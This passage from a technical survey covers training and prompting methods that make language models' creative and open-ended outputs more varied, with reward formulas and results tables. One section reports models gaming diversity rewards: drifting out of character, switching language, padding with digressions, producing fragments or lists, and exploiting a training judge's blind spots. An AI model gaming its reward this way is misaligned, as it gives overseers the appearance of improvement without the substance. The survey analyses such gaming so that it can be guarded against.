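The method, called GAPO, trained the models only on choosing from lists, but it also made their answers to other prompts more varied. Asked 500 times to name an item from an open category, such as a city or a celebrity, the 32B model gave an average of 147 different answers, up from 24. Its creative writing became more varied too. For stories of up to 100 words, the mean embedding distance rose from 0.31 to 0.44. For poems, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.20, while a measure of lexical diversity (one minus Self-BLEU, which tracks shared word sequences) rose from 0.73 to 0.93, so the poems changed much more in wording than in meaning. Anschel and colleagues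 cite unchanged accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge as evidence that quality held up, but those tests don't measure the quality of the poems.

*MaD-RL* (2026) also rewards a model for matching the frequencies of its answers to a target distribution, which doesn't have to be uniform. But a developer has to know the target in advance, and nobody can list every good plot for a story and how often each should appear.

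Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, combine a pairwise judge with a diversity bonus to train models on writing that has no list of right answers. Their method, PPR-GDE, splits each group of drafts into random pairs. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and the method drops the pair from the update if the verdicts disagree. A losing draft gets a reward of $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. A winning draft gets $\gamma$ times the length of the shortest winner divided by its own length, so longer winners get less.

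The diversity bonus depends on how far a draft's embedding lies from the average embedding of a small subgroup. PPR-GDE rescales these distances so that the most central draft gets 0 and the most distant gets 1, then multiplies them by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the result to the reward. Rescaling can turn tiny differences into large ones, as dividing by the standard deviation does in GRPO, so PPR-GDE turns the bonus off when the distances in a subgroup are nearly equal. This avoids rewarding noise, but it also means the bonus can't encourage variety once all the drafts have become alike.

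PPR-GDE adds its two signals, so a developer can limit how far the bonus can override quality, whereas Darling has no such limit. If $\lambda$ is no larger than $\gamma$, every losing draft gets at most zero and every winning draft gets more than zero.

Cao and colleagues tested three small Qwen models on role-play, where the model answers in character. They counted clusters of similar replies to the same prompt:

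| Model | Untrained | GRPO | PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE preserved more variety than GRPO in all three models, but never as much as the untrained model had. It also scored highest of all the methods for staying in character. However, the diversity bonus lowered the 3B model's score for the general quality of answers from 2.81 to 2.60.

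### How a model can game a reward for difference

When Cao and colleagues replaced the pairwise judge with ordinary quality scores and kept the diversity bonus, the number of clusters rose to 7.67, more than twice the untrained model's, but the score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. Drifting out of character is an easy way to make replies differ, and the weaker quality signal did less to discourage it.

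The lexical reward failed more visibly in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that models often raised their share of unique word sequences by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Single-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% of plain GRPO. An answer key exposes this kind of padding in mathematics, but a story has none, and a judge might even mistake an irrelevant digression for originality.

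Rewards based on embeddings have their own loophole, which is style. Albalak and colleagues trained versions of Diversified GRPO and Darling with a third factor in the reward, a draft's distance from answers that the untrained model had written. The two models changed in opposite directions:

| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Diversified GRPO with third factor | Darling with third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
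| Mean answer length (tokens) | 261 | 23 | 410 |
| Answers that use a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Judged quality | 90.5 | 77.3 | 88.4 |
| Distinct answers out of 64 | 18.1 | 33.4 | 28.1 |

When asked for the coolest unsolved problem, the Diversified GRPO model once replied "primes + even numbers = infinity." The judge scored this answer 11 out of 100 for quality, but it differed more from the untrained model's answers than most of the Diversified GRPO model's good answers did. Darling's model answered a request to describe a time traveler's first impression with a formatted list of observations. In both cases, part of the measured difference came from the form of the answer.

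Larger groups didn't reliably solve the problem. Albalak and colleagues trained Diversified GRPO, with the third factor, on groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 drafts. It did best overall at 32. At 64, the answers were furthest from the untrained model's, but quality fell to 69.1 and the distinct count to 24.5.

Different signals leave different openings, and most of the guards are simple:

| Signal | Cheap way to raise it | Possible guard |
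|---|---|---|
| Low probability under the model or its reference | Odd phrasing that the judge tolerates | A minimum quality score, as in MARA and DivPO |
| Unique word sequences | Synonyms, digressions, another language | A check on meaning and relevance |
| Embedding distance | Fragments, lists, a sudden change of tone | Limits on length and checks on format |
| Equivalence classifier | Small changes that the classifier mistakes for a new answer | A different classifier for testing, and human readers |
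| Frequency in a list | Answers outside the list | A penalty for invalid answers, as in GAPO |

The safeguard for the equivalence classifier matters for Darling's headline result. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's scoring classifier, so the two probably make some of the same errors. If a model trained with Darling learned to exploit one of these shared errors, NoveltyBench would count the result as variety.

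In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says no reasoning is needed. Before training with Darling, the 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, each with a long justification the user had asked it to leave out. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. The range of shops is a real gain in variety, but some of the variety comes from padding in the justifications.

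Albalak and colleagues propose a stricter count of distinct answers. It excludes any answer whose quality is below the untrained model's average for that prompt, and any that closely resembles something the untrained model wrote. For Diversified GRPO with the third factor, this cuts the count from 33.4 to 7.6. The filter is harsh, because it discards good answers that the untrained model could also have given. It also fails to catch changes of format. Darling with the third factor keeps 16.4 distinct answers, even though most of its answers now contain lists and its use of common function words (such as "the" and "of") has shifted more than any other model's in the comparison.

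## Rewarding different plans, genres, tones and names

A rise in embedding distance doesn't show what has changed in the stories. A writer asked for a second story would change something specific, such as the plot, setting, tone or narrator. Some researchers therefore argue that training should vary the plan behind a story, or reward differences in named features.

In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) offer some evidence for this view. They have a language model reduce each story to a graph of characters, places and events, then estimate how many edits would turn one graph into another. To test the measure, they replaced half of a story's words with synonyms, reversed its events, or swapped in an unrelated story. The graph distance ranked these changes in the expected order (synonyms smallest, unrelated stories largest) more reliably than the lexical and semantic measures.

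The evidence from readers is weaker. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked people whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. They gave three model judges a description of the differences that matter for each kind of task. Across all tasks, the judges' correlations with the human majority were 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. For creative writing alone, the judges' correlations were 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embedding distance. The creative writing comparison used 15 pairs, and people agreed with each other less about creative writing than about any other task.

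### Branching at the planning stage

*DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to plan before it writes. The plan has five parts: goal and audience, information and perspective, structure and logic, language and style, and presentation and experience. The model then reasons at length and writes the text. GPT-4.1 created training examples by working backwards from finished answers, writing a plan for each and revising the reasoning to fit it. The model learns this format through supervised fine-tuning on 43,000 examples.

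During reinforcement learning, DPWriter builds a group of eight drafts in stages:

1. The model writes 32 versions of the first part of the plan, and the program keeps the eight that differ most.
2. The model writes 32 continuations of each surviving plan. The program keeps one continuation per plan, again choosing for difference.
3. When all five parts are complete, the model writes the reasoning and the final text for each of the eight plans.

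Keeping one continuation per plan prevents a single early idea from dominating the group. It also takes a lot of generation, since the model writes 32 + 4 × 256 = 1,056 plan segments for each prompt to get eight drafts. The branching happens only in training, so the finished model has to produce varied plans by ordinary sampling.

The reward combines a reward model's quality score $q$ with a diversity score $d$, which counts the word sequences that appear in no other draft, divides by the draft's length and normalizes the result:

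$$r = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,q\,d \quad \text{if } q > \tau, \qquad r = q \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

DPWriter sets $\lambda$ to 0.6 and the threshold $\tau$ to 10 on the reward model's scale. The threshold should prevent weak drafts from being rewarded for oddness, but if $d$ runs from 0 to 1, the formula can give a draft above the threshold a lower reward than a weaker draft just below it. A draft with a quality score of 9.9 keeps the full 9.9, while a draft with a score of 12 and a $d$ of 0.5 gets only 12 × 0.7 = 8.4.

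Cao, Liu and colleagues compared DPWriter with plain GRPO, with Darling, and with GAPO, which rewards rare list items. Claude Sonnet 4 judged WritingBench and EQ-Bench, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the creative prompts in Arena-Hard. The distances are measured between embeddings and multiplied by 100.

| Model and training | WritingBench score | WritingBench distance | EQ-Bench rating | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | Arena-Hard distance |
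|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 6.32 | 9.07 | 660 | 11.0 | 22.27 |
| Darling | 6.23 | 8.82 | 666 | 10.1 | 21.67 |
| GAPO | 6.25 | 9.83 | 620 | 11.8 | 23.16 |
| DPWriter | 6.43 | 10.45 | 695 | 13.9 | 23.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 5.25 | 12.01 | 754 | 21.7 | 23.32 |
| Darling | 4.57 | 9.31 | 759 | 19.5 | 21.25 |
| GAPO | 4.57 | 10.65 | 730 | 20.5 | 23.57 |
| DPWriter | 5.31 | 12.03 | 829 | 29.0 | 22.56 |

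DPWriter got the best quality scores with both models. With Qwen, it also increased embedding distance, which is an independent measure because the reward doesn't include it. With Llama, embedding distance matched GRPO's on WritingBench and was lower than GRPO's on Arena-Hard.

The ablation on Qwen separates the planning from the reward:

| Version | WritingBench score | WritingBench distance | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
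|---|---|---|---|
| DPWriter | 6.43 | 10.45 | 8.66 |
| Without branching | 6.41 | 10.05 | 8.59 |
| Without the diversity reward | 6.30 | 9.19 | 7.99 |
| GRPO | 6.32 | 9.07 | 7.77 |

DPWriter produced 0.89 more distinct answers than GRPO, and the version without branching produced 0.82 more. When the program chose branches by embedding distance instead of word sequences, the count was 8.38, lower than without branching. So most of the improvement came from the diversity reward, which counts word sequences in the final text, not in the plan.

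DPWriter also limits the loss of variety more than it adds any. The Qwen model's distance on WritingBench was 10.99 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 9.07 with GRPO and to 10.45 with DPWriter.

Creative priming, in which a second model writes a hint before each answer, is better evidence for intervening before the text is written. Albalak and colleagues train only the model that writes the hints and leave the answering model unchanged. They reward a hint when the answers it leads to are good, varied and unlike the usual ones, so training never reinforces a particular answer. On their strict count of distinct answers, which excludes weak or familiar ones, creative priming averaged 22.8 out of 64, against 16.4 for the version of Darling that also rewarded distance from the untrained model's answers. The hints also multiplied the number of distinct answers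 by 4.5 to 10 on four commercial models not used in training.

### Fiction first, then rewards

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward named features directly. Their method, DivLM, begins with the base model and trains it further on 18 million tokens of fiction from 150 books, balanced by genre. The result can continue a novel but is poor at following instructions. They restore that ability by adding back part of what instruction tuning had changed in the model's weights:

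$$\theta = \theta_{\text{fiction}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

A larger $s$ made stories more complete and more faithful to the instructions, but less varied. With $s$ at 0.4 or below, the model couldn't stay above the quality threshold in the next phase, and at 1 it had too little room left to diversify. DivLM uses 0.6.

The second phase uses GRPO to train the model on 3,000 prompts from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, with ten stories per prompt. A judge model assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral). The reward for each of these features is highest when the ten stories are spread evenly over its categories.

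With ten stories and nine genres, the target is two stories in one genre and one in each of the others. If seven stories are fantasy and the other three are each in a genre of their own, each fantasy story earns 3/8 and each of the others earns 1. An extra penalty applies to groups that look balanced but use too few genres. For example, if five genres have two stories each, the penalty cuts each story's reward from 1 to 5/9.

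Names need a different formula because nobody can list them all. If $g$ of the $G$ stories in a group contain a name, that name contributes $(g-1)/(G-1)$, the fraction of the other stories that share it with any one of them. A story with the set of names $Q$ earns

$$R_{\text{name}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\nu\in Q}\frac{g(\nu)-1}{G-1}\right)^{h}.$$

Suppose five of eight stories contain "Elias". Each of those five shares the name with four of the other seven stories, so the name contributes 4/7. A story whose only name is "Elias" therefore earns 3/7 when $h$ is 1. DivLM sets $h$ to 5, which reduces the story's score to about 0.014.

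The model can reduce the penalty by adding names. A second name that no other story uses halves the average to 2/7 and raises the reward to $(5/7)^5$, or about 0.19. In training, this formula raised the number of different names in a group of ten stories from 28 to 62. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos therefore cap the divisor at the number of names the original model typically puts in a story. If the cap is two, a story with Elias and nine new names earns no more than a story with Elias and one new name. With the cap, the stories had 26 different names per group, and the number of repeated names fell from 4.7 to 1.5.

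DivLM averages the four feature rewards into a diversity score between 0 and 1. Its quality score is the fraction of three checks that a story passes: it follows the prompt, it contains no commentary about itself, and it is complete. A malformed story gets −1. DivLM adds the diversity score to the quality score only if the quality score is at least 2/3. Crossing this threshold always increases the reward, unlike in DPWriter's formula.

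A story can fail one check and still meet the threshold. An unfinished story with a diversity score of 0.8 earns 1.47, more than the 1.40 earned by a story that passes every check but has a diversity score of 0.4. The threshold keeps out broken stories, but it can let dull ones through because none of the checks measures how well a story is written.

### What each phase contributes

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested the models on 100 new prompts. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, including a version without the fiction training and one rewarded for embedding distance instead of the four features. Coverage is the fraction of categories that appear in a group of ten stories.

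| Measure | Original | Fiction training only | GRPO phase only | Distance reward | DivLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.922 | 0.742 | 0.994 | 0.959 | 0.990 |
| Genre coverage | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.319 | 0.382 |
| Tone coverage | 0.603 | 0.717 | 0.603 | 0.616 | 0.832 |
| Style coverage | 0.542 | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.539 | 0.801 |
| Name reward | 0.581 | 0.788 | 0.712 | 0.800 | 0.902 |
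| Average diversity reward | 0.378 | 0.570 | 0.447 | 0.486 | 0.705 |
| Embedding distance | 0.125 | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.226 |

Fiction training alone added more variety than the GRPO phase alone, but only 11% of the resulting stories were complete. Adding the GRPO phase afterwards fixed this and increased variety further. GRPO alone didn't change tone coverage, perhaps because it can only reinforce differences that already appear among the drafts. GRPO also weakens diversity rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pairwise diversity bonus keeps only 3/7 of its intended weight in a group of eight.

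The last two columns are the best evidence for rewarding named features. The two models have almost the same embedding distance, yet DivLM covers far more tones and styles.

Gemma-2-9B improved less. Its average diversity reward rose from 0.431 to 0.558 with fiction training and to 0.612 with both phases, but its tone coverage fell slightly in the second phase. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had tuned the settings only for Llama.

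### Gains outside the reward

Most of these measures are the ones DivLM rewards, and they depend on the judge's labels. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos checked those labels on 100 stories. The judge agreed with people 89.86% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.63% of the time, but those averages include the easier quality checks. For genre, the judge agreed with people on 82.7% of stories, and people agreed with each other on 80.6%. For tone, the figures were 81.7% and 84.6%.

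A judge can agree with people before training and still be exploitable during it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, when they rewarded a small Qwen model for solving math problems by different methods. Compared with plain GRPO, one version of the reward raised the training judge's count of methods in 16 correct solutions from 1.70 to 1.79. But the count from a separate judge, which had agreed with human labels 85% of the time, fell from 1.79 to 1.50. The model had learned to produce differences that only the training judge recognized. Nobody has run the same check on DivLM's genres and tones.

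DivLM improves on two measures that its reward doesn't include. The first is embedding distance, which rose from 0.125 to 0.226 for Llama and from 0.124 to 0.179 for Gemma. Human stories for the same prompts averaged 0.297. Raising the original Llama's sampling temperature to 1.2 increased the distance only to 0.138. About half of Llama's increase came from the fiction training, before any diversity reward.

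The second is human ratings. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| DDPO, which gives unusual winning texts more weight in DPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DQO, which rewards distance between embeddings | 4.01 | 2.82 |

These are real gains over two published methods, but the comparison makes DivLM look better than it should. DDPO finished fewer than 2% of its stories in the automatic tests, and DQO's embedding distance was almost the same as the original model's. The raters didn't see the version of DivLM trained on embedding distance, so their scores can't show whether naming the features caused the gains.

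Varying names may not require a reward. Fiction training had already produced almost two thirds of DivLM's gain in the name reward. Sahu and colleagues got a similar result with the same Llama model by fine-tuning it on text that a base model and an instruction-tuned model had written together. The share of proper nouns unique within a set of stories rose from 18.1% to 37.1%, but the stories' relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5.

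### When a target becomes a quota

DivLM's target is the same for every prompt. One prompt in its source data is about a lawyer whose client has found a genie and wants a wish without loopholes. That premise suggests comic fantasy, and a reader might enjoy ten comic fantasies with ten different twists. DivLM would give a higher reward to a set with one romance, one horror story, one historical story and so on, with only three or four of the ten being humorous. It doesn't reward variety in plot, so the set could get the highest possible score for genre even if the same loophole defeated the lawyer every time.

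A fixed list also encourages superficial compliance. Adding a spaceship may be enough to make the judge label a story science fiction, just as a new name is enough to earn the name reward. The list also reflects its makers' choices. DivLM's genres come from merging overlapping categories on the book site Goodreads, and its ninth genre, "other", includes both magical realism and dystopian fiction.

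DivLM is still far from filling its quota. Its genre coverage is 0.382, or about 3.4 genres in ten stories, up from 1.9. The share of stories that follow the prompt fell only from 99.7% to 98.1%, so the pressure for variety hasn't often overridden explicit instructions. But that check wouldn't catch a story that follows the instructions in a genre that doesn't suit them.

A better target would depend on what the prompt leaves open. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) distinguishes between features that a prompt requires, those it strongly implies and those it leaves open. Across 51,240 stories by five models, two models' stories for the same prompt were about 41% closer in their narrative features than stories for different prompts on similar subjects. Some of that closeness comes from both models doing what the prompt asked, and a reward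 for variety shouldn't discourage it.

DivLM's judge labelled each prompt by whether it constrains, implies or leaves open the genre, style and tone, but Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used these labels only to balance the prompt collection. With the same labels, DivLM could turn off the genre reward for the genie prompt and keep the name reward. The labels could also guide methods that don't retrain the model, such as randomly picking the story choices that each request leaves open, or keeping an archive with a place for each genre and ending.

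## Asking for several answers, probabilities or random choices

The methods so far retrain the model. Most writers can't do that, because the strongest models are available only through a chat window or a programming interface, but they can change the request. Training on quality alone concentrates a model on one answer per request. When someone asks for five different stories in one message, however, the answer is the whole set, and five copies of the lighthouse story would be a bad answer. Training to please a judge then favors variety. The model also keeps whatever quality its training gave it, and the approach should improve as models get better at following instructions.

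### Verbalized sampling

The best-known version is verbalized sampling, from the same 2025 paper in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues described typicality bias, the preference of raters for familiar text. They compare three kinds of prompt:

- An instance prompt requests one item, such as a joke about coffee.
- A list prompt requests several jokes about coffee.
- A distribution prompt requests several jokes and the probability of each. This is verbalized sampling.

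Their argument is that each kind of prompt collapses to a different mode, or single most probable response. Suppose post-training has collapsed the model completely, so that it always gives the mode. With an instance prompt, everyone gets the same joke. With a list prompt, everyone gets the same list, and picking at random from its $k$ jokes gives each one a probability of $1/k$. With a distribution prompt, the response is a list of jokes $y_i$ with stated probabilities $p_i$. Picking jokes in those proportions gives

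$$P(y) = \sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 if the two jokes are the same and 0 otherwise. If the list contained every possible joke, and each $p_i$ equaled the base model's probability for that joke, this would reproduce the base model's distribution exactly. If every stated probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so is every probability in the result.

The proof shows that a distribution prompt can reproduce the base model's distribution and that an evenly sampled list can't. It doesn't show that a tuned model can report the base model's probabilities accurately. A list of five also can't cover all possible stories, and a completely collapsed model would return the same five every time, so repeating the request would add nothing.

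The standard prompt specifies how many responses to write and roughly how long each should be. The model returns each one with a number from 0 to 1, which the prompt defines as the response's estimated probability "relative to the full distribution". A chain-of-thought variant asks the model to write out its reasoning before the list. A multi-turn variant asks for five responses and then for five alternatives, which the model writes with the first five still in its context. The multi-turn variant also replaces the probability with a "confidence" score for how typical the response is.

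A writer can also set a threshold, such as asking the model to sample only responses with a probability below 0.10. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds generally produced more variety, down to 0.001. The literal meaning of the number can't explain this. If a model gives each token of a 250-token story a probability of one half, the whole story has a probability of $2^{-250}$, which is less than $10^{-75}$, so every story meets every threshold. The number probably works as a request for something unusual. Its literal meaning is more relevant to short factual answers, but there the models often returned nothing when the threshold was below 0.01.

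### Results for poems, stories and jokes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the prompts on 100 requests each for poems, stories and jokes. They collected 30 texts per request, in lists of five where the method used lists. Diversity is the mean distance between embeddings, multiplied by 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality out of 100. These averages give equal weight to each model (nine for poems and stories, ten for jokes):

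| Prompt | Poem diversity | Poem quality | Story diversity | Story quality | Joke diversity | Joke quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (one text) | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.3 | 59.7 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 83.9 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 82.8 |
| With chain of thought | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 83.0 |
| Multi-turn | 23.2 | 66.4 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 81.7 |

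The standard prompt multiplied diversity by about 1.6 for stories, 1.9 for poems and 2.1 for jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give this range in the abstract of the version accepted at ICML 2026. The multi-turn variant added slightly more variety than the standard prompt and kept nearly all of the story quality.

The averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows diversity only:

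| Model | Poems: direct | Poems: list | Poems: verbalized | Stories: direct | Stories: list | Stories: verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.2 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 23.4 | 29.6 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 28.0 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| o3 | 13.2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
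| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.4 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 22.8 | 28.6 | 34.8 |

The loss in quality was just as uneven. With the standard prompt, story quality fell from 59.7 to 54.5 for GPT-4.1 and from 43.8 to 37.8 for Llama, but held steady for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. With the standard prompt on poems, only the Gemini models show that pattern. Gemini Pro gained 14.8 points and the smaller Flash gained 6.2, whereas GPT-4.1 gained 4.6 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gained 6.4.

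One experiment tracked Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, through post-training to see how much of the base model's variety verbalized sampling recovers. The base model's poems had a diversity of 45.4. With direct prompting, diversity fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's level. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30 throughout and was 66.8% of the base model's level after DPO. These percentages compare average distances between poems, so they don't show how many of the base model's poems have come back. New poems that were equally far apart would score the same.

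People noticed the difference too. Raters on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task and model | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, Qwen3-235B | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The paper's headline improvement of 25.7% in human ratings matches the gain for poems. The gain was about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes. Each score rests on only 30 pairs, and a single person rated most of them. The story ratings are still informative because the raters compared plots. They saw almost no benefit from DeepSeek-R1's plain lists, although the embedding distance between its stories rose from 24.8 to 41.8.

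### What the stated probabilities add

Based on the averages above, asking for a plain list produced 59% of verbalized sampling's gain for stories, 66% for poems and 85% for jokes. It is less clear whether the probabilities produced the rest.

Stated probabilities do carry information when the possible answers form a short, closed list. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 list US states with probabilities and compared these with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. The KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a plain list, which treats all fifty states equally. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar advantage for travel destinations. Asking once for a distribution over destinations produced a varied one, while asking for a single destination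 300 times produced little variety.

The writing experiments, by contrast, scored all 30 texts equally, even though the proof depends on picking them in proportion to their stated probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tried seven ways of wording the number, including percentages, confidence and perplexity, and found no significant overall advantage for any of them. A lower perplexity means a more likely text, so reversing the scale should have made some difference if the method depended on the models' estimates.

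Weighting by probability also failed to help in a simulation of people asked to donate to charity. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and the program chose one. Donation amounts were closer to those of real people when the program gave each reply an equal chance than when it used the model's stated probabilities. The largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions was 0.198 with equal chances and 0.246 with weighting, compared with 0.287 for a plain list and 0.390 for direct prompting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the model decided how many replies to propose in the equal-chance version but always proposed five in the weighted one.

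There is little reason to trust the numbers as estimates for open-ended writing. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked them only on closed sets such as states, countries and programming languages. It also cites a study by Xiong and colleagues in which models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100% and was usually a multiple of 5. That study covered confidence in factual answers, but a model that rounds its confidence in a fact is unlikely to estimate accurately how probable a particular story is.

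The plain list was also a weak baseline, because its prompt specified the number of responses and the format but not that the responses should differ. Asking for probabilities may have helped mainly by implying that the answers should vary, which a writer could request directly.

### A stronger list prompt

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried that in *Gacha Decoding*. Their list prompt asks for responses that are each "meaningfully distinct" and together cover the full range of good possibilities. They compared it with verbalized sampling on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, collecting 256 responses per request. The chat requests came from InfinityChat, a collection of open-ended questions people had asked chatbots. For images, the models wrote detailed captions, which an image generator turned into pictures.

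The scores are Vendi scores, which estimate the effective number of different items in a set. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they count only responses that pass a quality gate. To pass, a response's quality score must be above 95% of the same model's average for the same request with direct prompting. For example, if stories written with direct prompting average 16 out of 20, a story needs more than 15.2.

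| Model and prompt | Chat | Images | Stories | Stories without the gate | Stories passing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, list | 7.87 | 6.78 | 5.65 | 9.67 | 19.0% |
| Opus 4.8, verbalized | 4.10 | 3.58 | 6.91 | 8.31 | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.5, list | 7.19 | 5.86 | 6.63 | 8.70 | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.5, verbalized | 5.11 | 3.78 | 8.18 | 8.71 | 73.9% |

The list was clearly better for chat and images. Verbalized sampling was better for stories once the gate had removed the weak ones.

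Geng and colleagues suggest that the list did better here than in the 2025 experiments because they tuned its length and collected far more responses. They tried lengths from 8 to 256 and chose 8 for stories and 32 for chat and images. But they tuned verbalized sampling in the same way, so tuning alone can't explain why the list overtook it.

The larger number of responses matters partly because the two papers measure variety differently. Suppose a model writes the same five unrelated stories in each of six lists. Among the 30 texts, 83% of pairs are still different, so the mean distance that Zhang, Yu and colleagues used in the earlier experiments barely falls. The Vendi score used in the later experiments would stay at five however many such lists were added, so it penalizes repetition between lists much more.

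Verbalized sampling's advantage over the list prompt on stories may come entirely from a length instruction rather than from asking for probabilities. Geng and colleagues added a target of 400 words to the verbalized sampling prompt because without it the models wrote one-sentence snippets. The list prompt had no such target, and its stories scored much lower. For Opus 4.8, they averaged 11.8 out of 20, against 14.1 for verbalized sampling. A separate study of choosing between several models found verbalized sampling no better than asking for all the answers at once.

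### Random strings, personas and plans

Asking for a list increases variety within a single response, but two separate requests can still produce the same list. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) classifies methods by whether anything in the input changes from one text to the next. Verbalized sampling uses the same input each time, so the lists differ only because of the randomness of token sampling. The alternative is to put something different into each request.

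*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) has the model write a random string of characters and then use it to make a choice. To flip a coin, the model can add up the characters' numeric codes and count an odd total as tails. The codes in "kQ7" are 107, 81 and 55, which add up to 243, so the result is tails.

This works even when the characters are not very random. For independent characters, Misaki and Akiba prove that the error from using the sum shrinks as the string gets longer. For a coin, the chance of heads differs from one half by at most

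$$\frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is how far character $i$'s chance of having an odd code lies from one half. If every code is odd 70% of the time, each $d_i$ is 0.2, and ten characters bring the error down to about 0.00005. They prove a similar result for characters that depend on one another, using a more elaborate calculation in place of the sum.

Models can often describe a distribution but can't sample from it, and the method addresses this weakness. It reduced GPT-4o's error by 92% and DeepSeek-R1's by 98% on a choice between two options with unequal probabilities. Misaki and Akiba also report that it produced more varied answers on NoveltyBench than raising the temperature or paraphrasing the prompt.

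A story has no list of options for the sum to point to, so the model must decide what "kQ7" means for the plot. In Geng and colleagues' tests, a program supplied the random string, but it barely helped. The story score rose from 5.53 to 6.14 for Opus 4.8 and fell from 5.27 to 5.14 for GPT-5.5. Since the string was already random, the problem must be in how the models turned it into a story.

Personas are easier for the model to use. For each request, Geng and colleagues drew a different persona from a large collection and told the model to write as that person would, without making the persona a character. With Opus 4.8, this method scored 8.37 on stories, the best of the existing methods.

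Another approach is to have the model plan first, so that the ideas vary. Sampling plans in the ordinary way does little, because a model tends to repeat plans just as it repeats stories. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote a short plan at a raised temperature and then a story from it, Geng and colleagues measured a story score of 5.94, slightly below the 6.26 from direct prompting.

Zhang, Xin and Zhong use two methods to make the plans differ. In Diverse Outline, the model writes all the plans in one response, each made up of four to six keywords for tone, format, perspective and focus. In Keyword, the model names several dimensions and possible values for each, and a program assembles combinations that differ in as many dimensions as possible. They tested both methods with four models on five tasks, including stories and poems, and report more variety than with the earlier prompting methods, at similar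 quality.

They also measure how much of the plans' variety reaches the finished texts:

$$T = \frac{I(Y;Z\mid X)}{H(Z\mid X)}.$$

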